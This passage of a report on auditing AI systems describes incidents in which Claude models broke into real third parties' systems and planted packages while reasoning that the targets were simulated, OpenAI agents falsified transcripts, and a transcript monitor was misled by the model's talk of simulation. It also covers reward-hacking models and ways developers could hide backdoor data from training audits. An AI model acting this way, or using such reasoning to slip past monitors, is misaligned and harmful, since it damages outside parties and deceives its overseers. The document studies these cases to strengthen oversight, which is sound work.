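5. Compare the edited and unedited versions.

If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it took them for simulations, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often. The researchers tested this at action 67, just before the model committed to its plan, by editing the preceding results to include signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the test environment stayed near 45%. Signs that the system was real also made no significant difference to the model's actions when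 tested at action 58.

Next, the researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The belief in a simulation therefore mattered, but the outcome changed only when the model was certain that the host was live. Claude Mythos 5 seems to have carried on as long as it could still reason that the internet might be fake. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which is a more serious fault than the honest mistake described in July. The two would be very hard to tell apart in the original transcript.

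The timing of reminders also mattered. When the researchers inserted a message restating which systems the task covered, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% if it had taken one turn since, and in 40% if it had taken three. Without the message, it never stopped. The model's own recent turns apparently made it less likely to follow the instruction.

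The method also distinguished between incidents that look alike from the outside. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. In its reasoning, it stated plainly that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. The third model, an unreleased Anthropic research model, broke into a stranger's system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

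| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Engaged with the real target in 69% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real and long established | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
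| Research model | Nothing | Stopped in 5.5% of runs |
| Research model | Made the company look fictitious | 0% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real. The edit that would test one explanation for Claude Mythos 5 would have been useless for Opus 4.7, so the researchers had to guess which belief mattered before they could test it.

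A single transcript can mislead because it is only one sample from the model's policy. In the original transcript, the research model made a mistake, noticed it and stopped. On replay, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about two times in three. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

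In another edit, the researchers changed the research model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abort the task after accidentally making it impossible, but the abort command did not work.

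Resampling can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, because the command results are invented. The model also restarts in the middle of a transcript, so it may continue misconduct already in the transcript. The graders are AI models, and Anthropic's staff could not check all their verdicts. However, a grading error that affects every version equally distorts a comparison between versions less than it distorts an absolute rate.

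The researchers also used the tool described earlier that turns activations into text. In 19% of the 234 actions for which Claude Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated, the tool's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, since such descriptions can be invented. The company says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is surprising after a case in which written reasoning had misled the company. The resampling results are better evidence for the September reading.

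### Rebuilding the scene

Restarting a transcript tests a model partway through an incident. To measure how often models would cause such an incident from the beginning, Anthropic simulated one, using an AI model to play the rest of the world. The task could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82%. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

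The ranking is more informative than the rates, because the AI model that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also treated either the whole environment or only the people in it as fake, and this time it was right. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave if it were convinced it was dealing with real people, which is the case that would worry a regulator most.

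Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This suggests one possible way such behaviour arises in training, a question that OpenAI's agreement with METR had excluded. The experiment cannot establish what happened at OpenAI, because it used an Anthropic model and an easier attack.

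Inside access let Anthropic investigate its own training more directly. It found no single cause of the biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, but it did test a version with more training on when to accept failure and respect limits. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that version averaged 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic had left some exercises of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

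### What a model that still runs adds

Neither team could return to the original environment. OpenAI's agents had attacked a live company that has since blocked them, and nobody would let Claude act freely on PyPI again. The main difference in the evidence was whether the investigators could run the model.

| Question | OpenAI's agents | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Well documented, after the wider search | Well documented |
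| What reason did they give? | Mostly to learn about the scorer | The targets were simulated or part of the exercise |
| Did that reason drive the behaviour? | Plausible, but untested | Tested by editing transcripts |
| What would they do in a new setting? | Outside the agreed questions | Some evidence from simulations |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Outside the agreed questions | Studied, with no single cause found |

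With access to OpenAI's research model, the METR team could have taken a transcript up to the point where an agent decided to join the attack, inserted a statement that the scorer checks only the flag, and counted how often the agent still joined. This test would not have required Hugging Face's systems or OpenAI's internal server. If the agent had nearly always submitted the flag and finished, the result would have strongly supported the stated motive. If it had attacked anyway, the interest in the scorer might have been an excuse, or only one motive among several.

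Such experiments support limited counterfactual claims. Researchers can test only changes that they can write into the transcript, and their predictions are most reliable for the next few actions, before invented results replace too many of the environment's real responses. The experiments also do not establish the model's goals. An auditor who knows that Claude Mythos 5 proceeds unless it is certain that a target is real knows what the model will tolerate in pursuit of a task, but not what it would pursue without one.

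The two cases also suggest different lessons about written reasoning. The attack by OpenAI's agents made little sense without the mistaken belief revealed in their reasoning. Claude's reasoning, however, gave an explanation that Anthropic accepted in July and that one of its monitors would have accepted too. The monitor is an AI system that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the Claude Mythos 5 incident to it, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it took the talk of simulation as evidence that they were harmless. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. An auditor can guard against this by having one reader judge only the actions before anyone reads the model's account of them.

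Anthropic also had trouble selecting which transcripts to examine. Its July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that also had internet access. The company noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, and found the fourth incident in that group. OpenAI had likewise found a gap in its own review while preparing records for an outsider. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

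The resampling results are Anthropic's account of its own product, and Anthropic chose the edits and the graders. It has published the Claude Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. The terms are much broader than OpenAI's because METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers had received the same access to internal systems as staff. If that access lets them run the models, they can choose their own edits and test explanations that Anthropic did not consider.

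## Checking that records are genuine and complete

OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their first searches had missed relevant transcripts, and both were cooperating with outsiders at the time. An auditor who receives records from a company has to ask whether anyone has altered them, whether any are missing, and whether they concern the system people actually use.

Genuine records can mislead if others are left out. Suppose the video platform's recommender faced 1,000 choices between a video it predicted the viewer would watch for longer and one it predicted the viewer would rate more highly. It picked the longer watch 700 times and the higher rating 300 times. The platform then gives the regulator 400 of these rows, including all 300 in which the recommender picked the higher rating. The recommender now appears to favour the higher rating three times out of four, although nobody has changed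 any rows. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in cryptographic logs, where an operator can return only ten of twenty receipts and each of the ten will still pass every check.

### Fixing a record before the audit

A *commitment* fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. The company runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the company publishes the fingerprint of its log, reward code or weights before the audit, it cannot replace those files later without being caught.

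Logs usually need more structure than a single fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so an edit changes the fingerprint of that entry and every later one. The company could recompute the whole chain after an edit, so someone outside the company must hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. A *Merkle tree* combines fingerprints in pairs, then does the same with the results until one is left. To prove that a row belongs to a log of a million rows, the company needs to show only that row and about 20 fingerprints.

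Dated commitments to each version of Facebook's ranking would have alerted researchers to the changes Meta made during their 2020 study. But a commitment does not show that a record is true or complete. The transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified in July 2026 would still have had valid fingerprints. Events that nobody recorded would also still be missing, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

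### Looking for missing rows

*HANSARD* (2026) describes a simple precaution in which recorders outside the agent's control number every model call, tool call and message, so a deletion leaves a gap. This works only for channels that the recorders monitor. Recording can also fail by accident, most often when a system is under stress. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that several published designs let an agent carry on when logging fails. A stricter design withholds each decision until its record is safely stored, so a broken log can stop the service.

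A better check uses a second record that someone else wrote. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examines a firm's claim that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor compares the agent's log with the mail gateway's deliveries and the permissions stored on an authorisation server. Deliveries missing from the log suggest omissions, and logged emails with no matching delivery may be invented. In one of the constructed cases, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server holds no permission for that email. If the server's records are complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim.

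On a video platform, viewers' donated histories could serve the same purpose as the gateway. The platform would first commit to its log. The regulator would then draw 300 recommendations at random from the donated histories and look for each one in the log. Drawing them from the log instead would not reveal omissions, because the sample could not include missing rows. If 1% of the recommendations in such histories were missing from the log, the chance of finding all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding all 300 would therefore give roughly 95% confidence that fewer than 1% were missing, at least for viewers like the donors. The platform must not know who the donors are when it makes the commitment, or it could make sure to keep their rows.

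Sometimes a log is too large or too private to hand over whole, so the auditor gets a sample. The two sides should then agree on the sampling rule in advance and take the random numbers from a source neither controls. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, propose combining the sealed log's fingerprint with the first value a public random-number service publishes after the sealing. Anyone can recompute which rows this selects, but the company could not have known them when it sealed the log. *SciCheck* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026) also draw their samples only after the commitment. If the regulator had drawn 400 of the recommender's 1,000 choices this way, the rating would have won in about 120 of them, give or take 14, instead of 300.

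### Re-running part of the training

A company can commit to a reward file that it never used. To find out which reward and data produced a set of weights, an auditor can repeat some of the training. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out a cheaper procedure:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the whole dataset and uses it to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data would give an unrelated order, so it is very hard to find a second dataset that fits the same run.
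2. The developer saves checkpoints during training and gives them to the verifier with the data and code.
3. The verifier tests each checkpoint on a small sample of the data. A language model does slightly better on text it has just seen, so each checkpoint should show extra memorisation of the data that immediately preceded it.
4. The verifier re-runs suspicious segments, and some random ones, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

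In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the memorisation check exposed transcripts that the researchers had spliced together from two runs or padded with invented checkpoints. Checking the data order and memorisation takes about 1.3% as much computing as training, and re-running segments adds to that. The memorisation check can't reveal undeclared data, since the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Re-running did reveal it, but only in the segments the verifier chose. A developer could still hide a small addition, such as the few examples needed to plant a backdoor.

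The procedure also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until the model acts. This is a serious gap for auditing objectives, because many of the systems whose incentives worry auditors learn this way. However, Choi and colleagues extend the method to models that train on one large batch after another, which might cover a recommender retrained nightly on the previous day's log.

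An auditor who checks random steps can calculate the odds of catching a cheat. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor checks *s* of them, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. For ten checks in a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues give a 5% chance if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. Spot checks are therefore good at catching widespread cheating and poor at catching a single altered step.

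The researchers also tried aiming the checks at steps with unusual statistics. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with planted changes to the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In a third test, where the trainer had skipped some updates, the skipped steps did not look unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks. The comparison also makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers used their knowledge of the planted steps to decide how many checks each audit needed.

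Even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because computers round the result of each addition and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. If the auditor tolerates small differences, a dishonest developer can make changes small enough to pass. *ReplayAudit* avoids this by using matching hardware and software, and reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further and fixed the order of every operation, so that anyone can replay any step of their 1.6-billion-parameter model's initial training on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer. They hope that many volunteers will cover the whole run between them.

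### Proving a calculation without revealing it

Re-running requires the company to show its weights and data to someone. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this. The company commits to its weights, runs the model, and writes the calculation as a long list of equations. It produces a short proof that the committed weights satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, and learns nothing else about the weights.

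Until recently, proving long outputs took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 23 days for the commitments. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove the whole answer at once. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list a commercial system that handles 53 tokens a second on a 31-billion-parameter model, or 2,000 tokens in under 40 seconds. They warn that such figures come from different hardware and security settings. Proving training still takes far longer than the training itself.

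*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) uses such proofs for a task closer to an audit. The auditor chooses the test inputs only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adapt the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score on those inputs. Generating proofs for the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof supports a claim about the model's behaviour on the auditor's inputs, but reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model.

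These proofs usually cover a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, which may not behave exactly like the original. They also do not show that users received the output. A platform could prove what its recommender chose and then let another program rearrange the list.

### Whether the audited model is the one in use

Companies that resell access to language models have a motive to substitute cheaper ones. *KBF* (2026) tests for this by comparing the suspect service's answers with the official service's on questions near the edge of what the model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. Some resellers may swap the model for only a fraction of requests, a practice that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. In simulations, *KBF* still detected dilution 95% of the time when 15% of requests went to the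 cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that an honest service may run the right model with different settings, which a simple comparison can mistake for a swap.

Such tests need a trustworthy copy for comparison. A regulator with the recommender's committed weights could feed in some donors' viewing histories and compare the resulting rankings with what those donors saw. A mismatch would not prove deceit, since filters, live experiments and random variation also affect what users see. For agents, Zhao recommends checking that the identifiers of the model, its tools and its controls, such as approval steps, match the documentation, because the same model can act differently with different tools or permissions.

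### Trusted hardware and remote questions

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip also signs a statement, called an *attestation*, of which program it loaded. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this to run safety tests without showing the auditor the model or the company the test questions. The hardware published the score together with the model's fingerprint. Once the model is deployed, the hardware could also attest that a reply to a user came from the audited model.

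Their prototype ran on ordinary processors and generated about two tokens a second with a compressed 8-billion-parameter model. Trusted graphics chips have since removed most of the slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a slowdown of less than 10% on Nvidia's H100. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a slowdown of 1–3% with a careful set-up and 30–40% with some standard set-ups.

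In 2026, researchers released a working "auditor in a box", which runs an open-weight language model inside trusted hardware. The company and the auditor first sign a plan that lists the data, the instructions to the model, any other code and the permitted output. They then send in their encrypted data, and the hardware runs the plan and releases only the permitted output. That output can be a single yes or no, such as whether the company used a certain person's data in training. If the model wrongly flags something, the company can submit further evidence, which is judged inside the box under rules both sides have signed.

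A language model can answer questions that are hard to express as a formula, but it can also be fooled. Because its weights are public, a company could test wordings on its own copy until one made the model overlook a violation. The box also examines only what it receives, so an answer about one training system does not show that the company has no other. The designers therefore want a human auditor with inside access to return regularly and check that the box is still connected to the real training system.

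OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a simpler arrangement that leaves the data on the company's server. The auditor receives fake data in the same format, writes code that works on it, and submits the code for approval. If the company agrees, the code runs on the real data and the auditor downloads the result. The company can refuse to run the code, and the auditor has to trust that the server holds the real log. Having the company commit to a fingerprint of the log beforehand would help with the second problem, provided the code also checks the data against that fingerprint.

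The security of all trusted hardware depends on the manufacturer and on whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025, security researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to monitor the traffic between processor and memory on fully updated Intel machines and extract the keys that sign attestations. They could then run work outside the protected area and still pass Nvidia's checks. A company that runs the audit hardware in its own building would have the physical access this attack requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts of training in a data centre that both sides trust, which would reduce this risk.

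| Tool | Model sizes and costs in recent work | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 0.08 milliseconds per training step at 7 billion parameters (Xia and colleagues) | The entries were true and complete when the company sealed them |
| Re-running sampled steps | 7–14 billion; training is 13–50% slower at 7 billion (Xia and colleagues) | The unchecked steps were honest too |
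| Making every step replayable | 1.6 billion; training is about 5 times slower (Donaghy and colleagues) | Enough people replay enough steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | 13 billion; under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens with an older system (Xia and colleagues) | Users received that output |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 3–13 billion; 2–4 minutes per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step (Xia and colleagues) | The data is what the company says it is |
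| Trusted hardware | 229 billion; 1.5–3% slower to run. About 40 billion; 10–13% slower to train (Asad and Grunseid) | The manufacturer, the approved program and the machine's physical security |

### What a proved training objective leaves open

Together, these tools could show that particular reward code, run on a particular dataset, produced the weights now used to serve viewers. That would settle a record claim, and the regulator would no longer have to take the company's word for which reward it used.

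Even then, the proof might not show how the developer chose among several trained models. Choi and colleagues let developers add a number of their own to the starting fingerprint, so that they can run several experiments on the same data. A platform could train fifty recommenders on survey ratings, keep the one that kept people watching longest, and supply a valid proof for it without revealing that it had selected for watch time. To rule this out, the regulator would need commitments to all the runs and a way to check them against the company's total computing use.

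Proving which reward was used in training also does not establish what the system learned. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight policies on simple control tasks with the same method and reward, changing only the random seed. In new situations the policies chose the same action 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. The reward alone therefore reveals little about behaviour, although the policies may still have had the same goal, since different actions can serve one goal. A complete replay of training, including the seed, would identify the exact weights, but the regulator would still have to work out what objective the system pursues. For example, a flawless proof that the recommender imagined earlier was trained on ratings would not reveal that it had learned to select for minutes.

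To establish what a recommender has an incentive to do, an auditor needs facts about viewers as well as proof of the reward. In the earlier example of calm and angry clips, whether the recommender gained by changing a viewer's tastes depended on how strongly an angry clip affected her later clicks. The reward code, and any proof that the platform used it, would be the same in either case. The platform's records may not contain all the necessary facts. OpenMined gives the example of a streaming service that recommends a film before bed and never learns whether it disrupted the viewer's sleep. Its proposal would let an auditor combine the service's log with data held by other organisations, such as health records, without any of them handing over their files.

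## What access the law gives auditors and regulators

A sealed log or a zero-knowledge proof helps an auditor only if the company agrees to produce it. Laws can compel a company to hand over records, and some also let officials test a system. If the imaginary video platform had enough European users, its main regulator would work under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "very large" services, which Peers (2026) describes as those that 10% of the EU's population visit each month.

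### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Under Article 37, each of these services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The text from the Council of the EU requires the company to give auditors access to "all relevant data and premises", answer their questions and not hamper their work. The auditing firm may not take a fee that depends on the result, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or audit a company to which it has sold related services in the previous 12 months.

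The auditors give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on whether the company complied with its duties under the Act. None of those duties requires a recommender to have a particular objective, but several relate to its objective. Article 27 requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommenders and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not profile the user. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce risks to minors, public health and public debate, including risks from the recommender's design.

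Suppose the video platform's terms gave predicted satisfaction as the main parameter. An auditor could test this record claim by checking the weights in the ranking formula, but that would not show whether the trained recommender had learned to select for minutes watched.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how auditors must work, counts experiments and checks of algorithms among the tests they may use. Although Article 37 does not expressly let auditors experiment on live users, an auditor could therefore ask the platform to compare two rankings on the grounds that the audit needs it. If the platform refused and the auditor could not reach an opinion, the report would have to explain why. The platform must publish the report within three months of the audit's end, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but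 may leave out confidential information.

The first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok came out in late 2024. The auditors' methods come from auditing financial reports and IT controls, which change little during an audit. These methods work well for checking things like whether the menu offers a feed without profiling. They are a poor fit for a recommender that responds to its users and keeps learning from them, because its effect on people can change even while a control works perfectly.

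### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 also lets researchers apply for a platform's data through the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the EU country where the platform is based. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data is necessary and will be secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. If the applicant meets these conditions, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data.

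The platform then has 15 days to object, and it can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator decides within another 15 days.

A delegated act that took effect in October 2025 details the procedure and gives examples of what researchers may request. These include records of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of a platform's tests of new features before their release.

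Those test results could be more useful for auditing incentives than a much longer log. A platform that has shown two rankings to randomly chosen groups has already varied the policy and recorded how viewers responded. A researcher could learn from the results whether autoplay lengthens sessions or whether angry clips bring people back. Article 40 does not entitle the researcher to order a new test, so the experimental evidence available to outsiders is limited to tests the platform chose to run. If the platform never compared watch time with regret, for example, it has no results on that question to share.

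### What the Commission can demand

The Commission, which enforces the rules for very large services, has stronger powers than auditors or researchers. If the Commission or the national regulator asks, a platform must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. The trade-secret procedure that platforms can use against researchers does not apply to these requests, although officials must protect confidential information.

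| Power | What it covers | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 67 | Information from the platform, its auditors and others who may know about a suspected breach | Fines for wrong or misleading answers; fines for silence only if the Commission made the request by formal decision |
| Article 68 | Interviews | The person must consent |
| Article 69 | Entering premises, copying records, questioning staff, and access to and explanations of algorithms | A formal decision compels the platform to submit |
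| Article 72 | Access to and explanations of databases and algorithms, and orders to keep documents | For monitoring compliance; outside experts may assist |

A platform can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for supplying incomplete information and up to 6% for breaching its main duties. The METR investigators could not threaten OpenAI with a comparable penalty when they found that transcripts were missing, and they relied on the company to supply them. But a fine for incomplete records deters only if somebody can discover that records are missing, which requires a second source such as viewers' donated histories.

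An order to keep documents could also help when a platform replaces its system. If the Commission issued one early in an investigation, the platform would have to keep its dated ranking changes and test results. It is less clear whether a trained model counts as a "document", or what "access to algorithms" covers. On a broad reading, such access would include the recommender's weights and permission to run a copy on inputs that officials choose. Even with that access, officials would need separate evidence about how viewers respond.

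### Changing the live system

The Commission can make a platform change its service under several articles, though none of them describes the change as an experiment. It can order interim measures if a likely breach threatens users with serious damage. In a crisis that gravely threatens public security or health, it can require a platform to take measures, such as adapting its recommender, for up to three months. The platform chooses the measures and must report their effects in numbers as well as words. After finding a breach, the Commission can order the platform to end it.

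A remedy could still produce experimental evidence. In its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, the Commission suggested that the company switch off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. If TikTok made such a change for randomly chosen users first, officials could compare them with other users to learn how people respond, and perhaps how a recommender that keeps learning adapts to those responses.

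After certain breaches, the Act requires the platform to submit an action plan that includes an independent audit and specifies its method and timing. The Commission could reject the plan as inadequate if it would leave the effects unmeasured. But the Commission must establish the breach before it can demand a plan, so the audit's evidence would come too late to help prove that breach.

The Commission has brought cases without establishing what objective a recommender optimizes. Its first non-compliance decision, in December 2025, fined X €120 million over the misleading design of its blue check marks, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers' access to public data. The TikTok case more closely concerns what the platform is designed to achieve, but it depends on whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks of addictive features. The Act allows the Commission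 to fine a company that breaches its duties "intentionally or negligently", but the intention is that of the people who run the company. A regulator could prove it with a memo about screen time, regardless of what objective the recommender had learned.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems more generally, and its list of high-risk uses includes hiring software but not social media recommenders. For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, full access to the documentation and to the developer's training, validation and testing data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the other tests or found them insufficient.

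This order of access suits checking a product's paperwork, but it puts the most direct evidence of a system's objective last, because the code that computes the reward or loss may be available only after everything else has failed. Source code is also different from the trained weights. The Act mentions access to a trained model and its parameters in its rules for notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale, and again only as a last resort.

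The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both the developer and the organisation that uses the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs are meant to help trace risks and monitor how the system operates. They do not have to include the probability of each option the system could have chosen, which an auditor would need to estimate reliably how a different policy would have performed.

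Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until the rules apply, authorities have few duties to enforce under Article 74.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

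With such access and a set of transcripts, officials could resample an incident, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, to support counterfactual claims about the model's next few actions.

Article 92 might not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission could have asked to test GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but testing it would not have shown why the research model acted as it did.

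A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, adds some access for people outside government. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to the strongest released version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This would let evaluators test behaviour that ordinary users cannot reach, but it does not give them access to the users' side of a deployed service.

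### City and state laws in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after. Cen and Alur list a maximum penalty of $1,500 per instance. An independent auditor does the audit and the employer publishes a summary, but the auditor can rely entirely on data that others supply. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data.

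The central calculation is an *impact ratio*, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 24%, and the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. The same 0.8 could come from a tool trained to imitate past hiring decisions or from one trained to predict how long employees stay, so the audit cannot distinguish the two objectives. The city designed the audit only to measure average behaviour, which an auditor can do from supplied data if the data is genuine and complete.

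California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. The largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and it does not give evaluators a right of access.

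Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so it did not trigger mandatory reporting. An outsider who relied on the state's incident reports would have had no record of the attack and no transcripts that could explain it.

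As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Faster reports would help investigators preserve evidence such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used, but each report would still be the company's own account.

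### Federal access and the White House Accord

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials may only query a model or also inspect its weights and training records. Neither kind of access could show how the public responds to a model that has not been released.

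The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives outside auditors a role. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The accord sets out four layers: internal controls on each model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

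On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply.

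The auditors' task is also uncertain. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the accord's terms, auditors will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Under the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would instead hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess whether the controls operate as intended without learning much about model safety. For example, a check that Anthropic's transcript monitor was switched on and producing alerts would not have revealed how little of the Claude Mythos 5 incident the monitor could detect.

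Neither document specifies what the auditors may see. The companies and the White House have not yet said publicly whether auditors will be able to query unreleased models, read complete transcripts, inspect weights and reward code, or choose their own tests, or whether anyone outside the companies will receive the findings. The terms may differ between companies. OpenAI has presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as meeting its commitments, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

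The table below shows which claims each kind of access could support if the company complied fully. "Partly" means the access supplies some of the necessary evidence, or supports the claim only under certain conditions.

| Law or commitment | Record | Behaviour | Counterfactual | Incentive | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
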